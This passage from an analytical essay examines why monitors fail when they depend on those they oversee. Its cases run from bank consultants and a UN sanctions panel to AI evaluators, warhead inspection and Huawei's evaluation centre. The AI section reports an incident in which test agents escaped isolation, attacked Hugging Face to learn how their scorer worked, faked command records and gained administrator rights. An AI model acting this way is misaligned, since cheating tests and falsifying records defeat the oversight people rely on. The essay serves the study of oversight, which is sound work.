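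Internal e-mails supported the department's case. One PwC director repeatedly sent colleagues messages that the department believed put keeping the client happy ahead of an objective inquiry, and nobody at the firm objected. PwC responded that the matter concerned a single engagement completed more than six years earlier.

The bank paid far more than its consultant did. It settled the original violations for $250 million in June 2013, according to Business Insurance's *PwC settles with New York regulator over work with Bank of Tokyo*. In November 2014 it paid another $315 million for pressing PwC to weaken the report, according to the Bank of England's *PRA imposes fines on The Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ Limited* (2017). British regulators later fined the bank £17.85 million for not being open with them about the New York case. The bank therefore paid more for interfering with the monitor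 than for the conduct under review, though in 2008 it could hardly have known that it would.

Deloitte's work for Standard Chartered followed a 2004 agreement between the bank, New York's banking regulator and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York about weaknesses in the bank's controls. The regulator accused Deloitte of a lack of autonomy, saying it had removed a recommendation about money laundering from its final report because the bank objected. Deloitte had also given Standard Chartered confidential information about other client banks. The investigators found no evidence that Deloitte had helped the bank launder money, according to the Washington Examiner's *NY regulators fault Deloitte's bank consulting* (2013). Deloitte said it had entered its agreement with the regulator voluntarily and would help develop better standards for consultants.

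Promontory resisted more strongly. In its *Report on Investigation of Promontory Financial Group, LLC* (2015), the New York State Department of Financial Services accused the firm of softening the language of its reports and omitting terms that might have alarmed regulators, sometimes at the request of the bank or its lawyers. Promontory responded by accusing the department of "regulatory overreach" and of having its own conflicts of interest (Zagaris 2016). The two sides settled fifteen days after the report's date. Promontory said it was glad to resolve the matter and remained committed to integrity.

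Export Law Blog's *NYDFS Disciplines Consulting Group for Engaging in Legal Analysis* defended Promontory, arguing that the regulator was punishing the firm for doing legal work. Whether a transfer breaks sanctions can depend on exemptions and on facts that the bank knows best, so a client's comments on a draft may correct real mistakes. The settlement did not resolve this disagreement, because no court tested the evidence. The settlement also held work from 2009 to 2011 to the department's "current requirements", in the words of Orrick's *Financial Consulting Firm Agrees to Pay $15 Million to Resolve NYDFS Investigation* (2015).

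A regulator who sees only the final report cannot tell whether changes to it corrected errors or hid problems. Better Markets' *Deloitte Pays New York $10 Million Penalty, Halts Service* (2013) lists a minor reform that may therefore be the most useful part of the Deloitte settlement. It requires consultants to keep a record of every recommendation that a bank did not adopt. The client can still argue with the consultant, but the regulator can see how the disagreement was settled and why. Promontory's settlement relied more on the firm's word, since it required Promontory to attest that its future reports would reflect its own best judgement.

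The firms were penalized four to eight years after the work. In the meantime, they had collected their fees and could seek more work from the same clients, so firms hoping for the next contract have less to fear from exposure than the eventual fines suggest. In all three cases, the regulator had to open its own investigation to learn what the consultant had done.

By then the department had tried a different arrangement with Standard Chartered. In August 2012 the bank agreed to pay $340 million over transactions worth at least $250 billion. It also had to accept a monitor for at least two years, who would report directly to the regulator (Lawsky, 2012, *Statement from Benjamin M. Lawsky, Superintendent of Financial Services*). Two years later the department ordered the bank to pay a further $300 million because it had not fixed its problems as promised. A direct reporting line prevents the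 client from rewriting the findings before they reach the regulator, but the department still needed its power to impose penalties to make the client follow them.

### A panel that one government could close

North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006 because of its nuclear and missile programmes. From 2009 a Panel of Experts helped the Security Council monitor the sanctions. The UN appointed and paid its eight members. They investigated possible violations and published detailed reports twice a year, but they had no power to stop a ship or freeze an account. The panel's mandate had to be renewed every year, and any of the Council's five permanent members could veto the renewal, as Radio Free Asia's *Russia's veto on North Korea sanctions watchdog sparks international criticism* (2024) explains.

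Russia, one of those five members, became a subject of the panel's work. The sanctions forbid North Korea from exporting arms, and in March 2024 the panel reported that it was investigating claims that North Korea had shipped weapons to Russia for use in Ukraine. On 28 March, thirteen members of the Council voted to renew the panel's mandate and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal. The mandate expired on 30 April.

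Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, gave a different reason for the vote, saying that Western countries were trying to "strangle" North Korea and that the sanctions had become irrelevant and "detached from reality", according to an Associated Press report in Medicine Hat News (2024). The United States, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain rejected this explanation. In a statement published by the Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, they called the veto an attempt to silence independent investigation of violations by North Korea and by Russia itself.

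Nebenzia's argument has some force against the sanctions, since North Korea kept building weapons throughout. It is a weaker explanation for the vote, which left the sanctions in place and removed only the people who reported on whether states obeyed them. Russia had also used its veto in August 2023 to end the mandate of UN experts on Mali, who had linked the Russian mercenary group Wagner to widespread abuses (Eagle News' *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions* mentions both votes). Russia's motives can only be inferred, but it had a plain conflict of interest, and the Council's rules allowed it to vote anyway.

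In October 2024, eleven countries set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). The members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Neither Russia nor China is a member, so neither can veto the team's work.

The MSMT had published three reports by September 2026, each on a single subject. The first covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The second, published in October 2025, covered hacking and North Koreans who do computer work abroad under false pretences. According to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*, the MSMT found that North Korea had stolen at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency in the first nine months of 2025, including $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit.

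MSMT's latest report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), concerns North Koreans who work abroad and hand over nearly all their wages to the state. It relies on public sources and on information from the participating governments. The team says it could not independently verify everything in the media reports it used, but it has high confidence in its conclusions. Before publication it notified 35 countries so they could respond, and it included replies that contained substantial new information.

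The team's estimate of the number of North Korean workers abroad shows how hard it is to monitor from outside. The estimate ranges from 35,600 to 101,280, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*. Nearly all the workers are in China and Russia, the two permanent members of the Security Council that do not take part in the team. News reports can make such estimates look more certain than they are. For example, The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) gives the number simply as around 100,000.

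In late October 2026 the eleven countries and the European Union issued a statement that highlighted the team's findings and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026). These governments might have imposed some of the sanctions even without the team's reports, since much of the evidence in the reports came from their own files. North Korea calls the team's work illegal and says its agreements with other countries give it a legitimate right to send workers abroad.

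Russia can't veto the team, but the team has less authority than the old panel had. All its members already opposed North Korea's weapons programme, so Russia, China and North Korea can dismiss its reports as the claims of an opposing side. The reports may still be right, but they are less useful for persuading a government that isn't already convinced. The eleven countries seem to recognise this, since they still want the Council to restore the old panel. The Council's own committee on North Korea was struggling to function, and still had no chair for the year when Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) came out.

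### Not seeing, not reporting, not acting

Monitoring failed at different points in these cases. Some monitors never saw the violation. Others saw it and kept quiet, or described it so mildly that a reader would miss it. In other cases a warning reached people with the power to act, who did nothing or acted very late.

| Failure | Oil-for-Food | New York banks | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not seeing | Cargo inspections could not reveal surcharges or kickbacks, and smuggling lay outside the inspectors' job | The regulator saw the consultants' final reports, not the arguments behind them | The MSMT must estimate what happens inside China and Russia from outside |
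| Not reporting | A bribed inspector concealed extra oil on the *Essex*, and BNP kept the names of traders from the UN | PwC removed the description of the bank's instructions, and the regulator made similar complaints about Deloitte and Promontory | Russia ended the panel that had been reporting |
| Not acting | Iraq collected surcharges for a year and a half after the overseers' warning | The regulator did act, but years after the work | A permanent member could block any response by the Council |

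Making monitors more independent mainly helps ensure that they report what they find. Even incorruptible inspectors would have needed access to bank records to see the surcharges. Neither independence nor access would have helped the panel on North Korea, because the Security Council could act on its reports only if no permanent member objected. Monitors also need to report to someone who can act and who is not implicated in the findings.

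These failures also differ in how likely anyone is to discover them. An ignored warning is fairly easy to find because it is in writing. A softened report leaves traces in drafts and e-mails, which New York's regulator could demand. A violation that no monitor saw may stay hidden indefinitely. The Volcker inquiry could list Iraq's secret payments contract by contract mainly because Iraqi ministries supplied their records after Saddam Hussein's government fell, and few monitors can count on such help.

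A regulator who receives a clean report on Larkfield would face the same uncertainty. The report would look the same whether Larkfield had kept to its training limit, the inspector had not known about the second building, or the inspector had dropped a paragraph after a long call with Larkfield's lawyers.

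## Outside evaluators who depend on the AI company they assess

METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, has a policy of taking no payment from the companies whose models it assesses. A company therefore can't pressure METR by threatening to withhold a fee, as a bank could with a consultant. But METR still can't start work until the company gives it access. An outside evaluator usually needs model access, computing credits, records, staff time and permission to publish, and a company that restricts any of these limits what the evaluator can find or publish.

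An evaluator that works for free may still have something to lose by reporting a violation. In the condition q × L > b, b is the business an evaluator would lose by reporting honestly. Only a handful of companies build the models that METR exists to study, so for METR b includes the next invitation to evaluate a model, which may be worth more to it than a fee.

### What the company supplies

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final version and a "railfree" version, both through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model running on the company's own computers. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working through a problem. An evaluator with this kind of access can read what the model writes but has no copy of the model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy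 group, argues that some serious risks cannot be found through an API alone and that evaluators also need the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the systems it runs on.

An API can also expose the evaluator's methods to the company. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that results are hard to trust when evaluators have no privacy from the model's owner. For instance, a company that could read the test questions might train its next model to answer them well.

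Credits determine how many tests an evaluator can run, and the company's rate limit determines how quickly. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator with credits for 100 attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it happen, while one with credits for 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance. Both might truthfully report that they had seen nothing dangerous.

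A company can mislead an evaluator by selecting which records to share. The evaluator can describe 300 logs correctly without knowing what happened in the ones the company did not hand over. Conversations with staff can reveal such gaps. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that employees tell outside researchers what they are missing. Such disclosures are less likely when the company chooses which employees the evaluator meets.

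Evaluators may also need the company's permission to publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, but the statement is much better than not knowing whether anything is missing.

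### METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) try to break into software through a specified weakness. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents given one began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a shared message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

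OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on METR's staff. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

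| What they needed | What OpenAI supplied | How this limited the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved | They could not run tests on the internal model that accounted for the other 95 per cent |
| Credits | About $400,000 worth, with a rate limit that rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute | The credits paid for analysis by OpenAI's own model |
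| Records | 1.2 million message-board entries and about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work | They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves |
| Staff time | Detailed conversations with nine researchers | They relied on staff to explain how OpenAI had put the data together |
| Permission to publish | The right to describe the scope and terms of the inquiry | OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |

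Wijk and colleagues say that METR took no payment for the inquiry, and disclose the free credits in a footnote to that statement. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) is more critical, saying that the credits OpenAI supplied paid for the inquiry into its own agents. Both descriptions are accurate. METR could not spend the credits on salaries, and nothing in its account suggests that receiving the credits depended on the findings. But without them, METR would have had to cover a large cost itself or do much less.

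A more serious concern is that the investigators used the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They did not catch it lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. A rival company's model would have been less connected to the events, though OpenAI might have been reluctant to share its confidential transcripts with a competitor.

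OpenAI gave the investigators more complete records as the inquiry went on. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They pointed out in a draft that this set was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set, using a simpler and broader search. The investigators were then able to correct some mistakes. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was the name of an agent.

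They also tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the message board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimate that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 per cent of it. This is a good check because messages from a missing agent would have no matching transcript. But it could not reveal activity missing from both the message board records and the transcripts, both of which came from OpenAI.

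The investigators relied on OpenAI's word for some facts. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. On 6 July, OpenAI had replaced the software behind an earlier message board, which erased its messages. Apart from one transcript, the investigators saw nothing from before that date, and they had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical step between 26 June and 6 July.

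Even if OpenAI was honest, the records it handed over could have been false, because the agents were trying to falsify them. In over 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments. But according to OpenAI, by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board the next day. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, but they cannot rule it out.

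The agreed scope probably limited the inquiry more than any of this, because the inquiry could examine the agents' conduct thoroughly and still reveal little about OpenAI's. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added, about which models took part, what they did and why. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how training had produced the behaviour, how far the agents had penetrated OpenAI's own systems, or whether its planned repairs would work. The period under review also ended on 13 July, although the agents continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after that.

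OpenAI limited direct quotation from the agents' reasoning to 30 passages, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They admit that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions, which were unflattering to OpenAI, and this counts against the idea that they buried bad news. But their admission is direct evidence that b can matter even when nobody pays a fee.

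A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants more access, with outside experts able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data.

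### AEF-1 and its loopholes

Evaluators have written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, issued a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025, according to *Governance* by Transluce, the nonprofit member that founded and chairs the forum. Evaluators can publish a completed AEF-1 checklist with their reports.

After the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman described the forum's ties to the AI industry in his first post, people involved in the project pointed him to the AEF-1 standard. He examined several of its clauses, and in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) says the standard misses conflicts of interest that ordinary policies in medical research would catch.

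Section 2.2 says that the company under evaluation must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. Bak-Coleman objects that this does not stop a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Under this clause alone, OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, and the evaluator would then have a reason to be harsh.

Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including, under its third item, shares that a competitor of the assessed company holds in the evaluator. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models and is now one of OpenAI's assessors. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it but could continue the assessment. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

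The fifth item of section 2.4 is whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously works for the company or a direct competitor. This leaves out people who have just left the company or are about to join it. Scientific journals usually ask about earlier years too (*PNAS* asks about 48 months). Bak-Coleman points to METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. His source is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR did tell its readers about the talks, even though that question didn't require it to.

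Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An investor in an AI company could fund a charity that supports the organisation assessing that company, and no specific question on the checklist would reveal it. He adds that the standard cannot deal with the leverage a company has through future access. An evaluator may soften a report in the hope of being invited back. The admission by Wijk and colleagues supports this objection, and a disclosure form can't do much about the problem, since every evaluator that hopes to return has the same conflict.

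In his earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that certain donors have moved their shares into charities, or that former employees of AI companies have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than individual intentions, and that the public has to be able to trust that structure. He borrows a test from METR's own policy, based on whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment.

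Bak-Coleman shows that ties exist, but not that any of them changed a finding. Few people understand these models well enough to test them, and many of those who do have worked at the companies that build them. Excluding everyone who has would leave evaluators who were independent but less likely to notice problems. The forum could instead ask about recent jobs, job offers and donors' shareholdings, which would have few drawbacks by comparison and exclude no one.

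### Working inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". The AI Evaluator Forum then published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calling for access equal to that of a company's highly privileged employees, private conversations with relevant staff, and direct communication with the board. Under its conditions, companies could not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. The forum also wants funding that would continue after an unflattering report, which partly answers Bak-Coleman's point about future access.

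Over the summer, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two could see internal code and documents, but OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site and they used devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The agreement let OpenAI redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose where it had done so. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

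In October, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni added that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. It is unclear from the public statements who is right. Both accounts could describe the same conduct, if the employees gave evaluators information that OpenAI considered off limits. Either way, employees who are unsure what they may share have a good reason to tell evaluators nothing.

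On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, another group that tests models for dangerous behaviour. Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

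Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI against rumour and mistakes. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to attest, which alerts readers that something may be missing. But if only an employee could provide the information, OpenAI can prevent Apollo from publishing it by declining to attest. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance, so such an employee could not raise a complaint about OpenAI with Apollo in confidence.

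Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will use its "deep access" to monitor training, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). An assessor that helps to fix a model may later have to judge its own work.

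None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Von Arx. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Companies also have reason to be cautious, since an evaluator who works at several of them could carry secrets from one to another. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi credits OpenAI with choosing good assessors without being forced to, but concludes that the terms do not fulfil Altman's promise. That seems right, because an ordinary employee can speak to a colleague without asking the company first.

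### Who appoints the evaluator

OpenAI says that these agreements fulfil its commitment under the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Its signatories agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and would probably gain from the accreditation rules she recommends. But the gap she describes would let a company choose its own evaluator, agree a narrow scope with it and still meet the commitment.

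California's legislature took a more formal approach in SB 813, which it passed in August 2026. As Stan describes it, the bill requires a state agency to certify independent organisations to test advanced models by 1 January 2028. Certification can keep out unqualified evaluators, and the threat of losing it adds to L. But it does not determine who picks the evaluator for a particular company. Gujarat's regulator also certified its auditors, yet many filed false reports while the plants could choose among them.

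Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, which would make evaluators less financially dependent on any one company. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies created, provide the initial money and bring together the founding members. The companies would still have collective influence over the evaluators unless someone else chose the evaluators and set their pay. Gujarat's trial combined its central pool with a random draw for this reason.

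Neither pooled funding nor random selection would give an evaluator access if the company refused it. The European Union is closer to solving that problem. It appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to Stan, and its AI Act gives the European Commission powers to demand access to models. According to the Future of Life Institute, draft rules published earlier specify that this includes a model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. An evaluator backed by these powers would have less reason to worry about being invited back, because the company could not refuse access, but the evaluator would still be examining the company's model on the company's machines.

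## Inspecting equipment that the inspected party built

Equipment that an inspector uses inside a monitored party's secure building has to satisfy both sides. The inspector needs *authentication*, assurance that the equipment gives true results, and the monitored party needs *certification*, assurance that it reveals nothing beyond what the two sides agreed. Larkfield's inspector would rather bring a computer than use the borrowed workstation, but Larkfield would worry that the inspector's computer could copy its models or its customers' conversations.

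Steps that reassure one side about a device tend to worry the other. An inspector who builds a device and locks it away until the visit has good reason to trust it, but could also have hidden a recorder inside. If Larkfield, the inspected party, takes the device apart to look for one, it could also alter the readings.

Scientists working on nuclear disarmament have studied this conflict for decades. A treaty might require a country to dismantle some of its warheads while foreign inspectors check that the warheads are real. The inspectors cannot look inside, because the design is secret and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others build nuclear weapons. They cannot read an ordinary radiation detector either, because a warhead's radiation reveals a good deal about its contents.

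### Measuring a secret object

An *information barrier* lets a detector measure a warhead but shows the inspectors only a yes or a no. The two sides first agree on a question, such as whether a sealed container holds weapons-grade plutonium. Weapons-grade plutonium contains little plutonium-240 compared with plutonium-239, and the two isotopes emit gamma rays at different energies. The detector counts the gamma rays at each energy, and a small computer works out the ratio of the isotopes, compares it with the agreed limit, and turns on a green or a red light. The host keeps the equipment afterwards in case it retains some trace of the measurement.

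A series of yes-or-no answers can still reveal secret information. If inspectors could ask whether a container held more than three kilograms of plutonium, then more than three and a half, then more than four, they would soon know the mass. The two sides therefore have to agree on the number of measurements as well as the questions.

A green light also shows only that the object has the agreed properties. A plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium might pass this kind of test without being a warhead. Comparing each object with a reference warhead is stricter, but inspectors then need a reason to believe the reference is genuine, such as having picked it themselves from a deployed missile.

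A rigged information barrier could show a passing result for anything, whichever test the inspectors choose. They could not detect this, because the barrier exists to keep the underlying data from them.

### Who builds the device, and which one to use

| Who builds it | What the inspectors fear | What the host fears |
|---|---|---|
| The host | A device that always shows green | Little, since it knows what is inside |
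| The inspectors | Changes that the host makes while checking the device | A hidden recorder or transmitter |
| Both together | Changes to a particular unit after the two sides agreed the design | The same |

Joint design lets both sides understand how the device should work, but it does not show that the unit being used matches the design. The inspectors cannot check this by examining the unit after the measurement, because the host will not let it leave the site. A common solution is to build several units to the same design and choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

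Suppose the host builds ten units and rigs one of them. The inspectors draw one unit by lot for the measurement and five others to dismantle at home, leaving four in storage. The rigged unit has a 10 per cent chance of being used for the measurement and a 50 per cent chance of being dismantled, so the host is five times as likely to be caught as to succeed. If the host tried this with a new batch at each of five inspections, its chance of escaping detection every time would be about 3 per cent.

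Rigging more units does not help the host. With two rigged units, it succeeds only if one is in use and the other is among the four in storage, which has a probability of about 9 per cent (2/10 × 4/9). The chance of being caught rises to 78 per cent. The host can protect itself the same way, by dismantling a random selection of the units that the inspectors built.

These figures assume that dismantling a rigged unit always exposes the rigging. If each examination had only a 1 per cent chance of finding it, the host could rig all ten units and still have a 95 per cent chance of going undetected. Back-checks have the same limitation.

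### Experiments without real warheads

Britain and Norway began testing such methods together in 2007, with VERTIC, a London treaty-verification organisation, as an independent observer. In a June 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain playing the inspecting country. The mock warhead contained radioactive cobalt-60 instead of plutonium. The inspectors used tags and seals to follow it through a simulated dismantlement, and checked for the cobalt with an information barrier that the two countries had designed together. A second exercise, held in Britain in 2010, focused on how a host can admit foreign inspectors to a sensitive site without letting them see too much.

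The two governments concluded that a country without nuclear weapons could help verify disarmament without learning how to build them. The exercises are good evidence that the procedures are workable, but weaker evidence about the equipment, because the participants were partners with little to gain from sabotaging it. Nobody had yet solved the problem of how inspectors could authenticate a device that had been in a hostile host's custody.

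In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to inspect warheads without the electronics. Inspectors would fire neutrons through a warhead at detectors that record each hit as a tiny bubble in a gel. Before the test, the host secretly loads the detectors with bubbles that complement the pattern of a reference warhead. For example, if 600 neutrons would pass through the reference at a certain spot, the host loads 400 bubbles into the detector behind it. After neutrons pass through an identical warhead, every detector shows about 1,000 bubbles, and the inspectors learn only that the two objects match. A different object leaves some totals too high or too low. The host cannot load false numbers to help a decoy pass, because the inspectors choose at random which set of detectors to use on the reference and which on the object under test.

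This is a physical version of a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Philippe and colleagues tested it in 2016 on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. They could confirm that two arrangements matched without revealing the pattern, and could tell when the arrangements differed. In 2018 Vavrek and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested another method, which masks the reading with a foil whose composition the inspectors do not know. It distinguished stand-ins for genuine warheads from stand-ins for fakes. Neither team used a real warhead, and both methods still need a trustworthy reference.

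In 2019, Kütt and Glaser described an information barrier that kept the electronics but made them very simple. It was built around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II home computer. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, so an inspector can realistically examine all of them. Its age also makes sabotage less of a concern, since nobody making the chip in the 1970s would have thought of interfering with a warhead inspection decades later.

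### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

Britain faced a similar conflict over telephone networks. Its operators were buying large amounts of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and the government wanted to know whether the equipment was safe, but Huawei wanted to keep its source code confidential. Under a 2010 agreement, Huawei set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and has paid for it ever since. The centre's staff, just under 40 people in its later years, worked for Huawei and examined its products for the government and the operators.

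After Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee looked into the arrangement, the government reviewed it and published a summary of the *Huawei cyber security review* (2013). According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *HCSEC Report*, one of the review's main recommendations was to create the board. The board first met in 2014. Its chair is now the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its deputy chair is a senior Huawei executive.

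The terms of reference appear in the board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). The board works by consensus, but GCHQ makes the decision when members disagree. GCHQ also leads the appointment of the centre's senior managers, and the NCSC decides which products matter to national security. The government pays for a yearly audit of the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters, although Huawei's deputy chair has a say in choosing the auditor.

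Authentication and certification both affected how the centre was staffed and housed. Its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and the NCSC sponsored their applications. When the centre moved in 2018, British officials approved the new building as secure, and Huawei's headquarters approved it for storing all of the company's source code.

### Source code and the software in the network

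Programmers write *source code*, which people can read, and other programs turn it into a *binary*, the instructions that a machine runs. An inspector who reads harmless source code learns nothing about the network if the equipment there runs a binary made from something else. Checking that the supplier's binary came from the source code requires a *repeatable build*, in which the inspector independently builds a binary from the same code and compares it with the supplier's. The two need not be identical, but the inspector has to be able to explain any differences.

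For years, the centre could not do this. The board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes two problems it had raised in 2017. Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only a subset of the source code, and Huawei could not get a consistent result when it built the same product twice. Huawei sent the code again by the end of 2017, and every new package contained more than the old one.

The audits of the centre's independence did not reveal these problems. In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the auditors had found nothing of high or medium priority, and that their two advisory notes concerned the centre's cleaners and its recruitment agencies. The auditors were checking whether Huawei interfered with the centre's management, and staff could be free of such interference while still reading incomplete code.

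The board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) explains why the builds were so hard to repeat. The computers Huawei used to build its software still held files from earlier builds. Some of its tools could produce different results from the same input, and components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. These are signs of disorder, but they also make deliberate tampering harder to find, because so many differences had innocent causes that the centre could not treat an unexplained one as suspicious.

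Repeatable builds can link a binary to its source code, but as the board pointed out, that link doesn't guarantee that the code is secure or well written. The build tools could also add something harmful, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in a 1984 lecture.

### What the board reported

| Year of the work | Products evaluated | Matching source code to binaries | Huawei's progress, according to the board |
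|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | One of four trial products had a repeatable build | Engineering shortcomings created new risks |
| 2018 | 39 | No operator could deploy that build, and checks on the other three were unfinished | No material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | The centre had matched eight builds | Limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | Huawei supplied eight builds that met the standard | Progress on particular faults, but no overall improvement |

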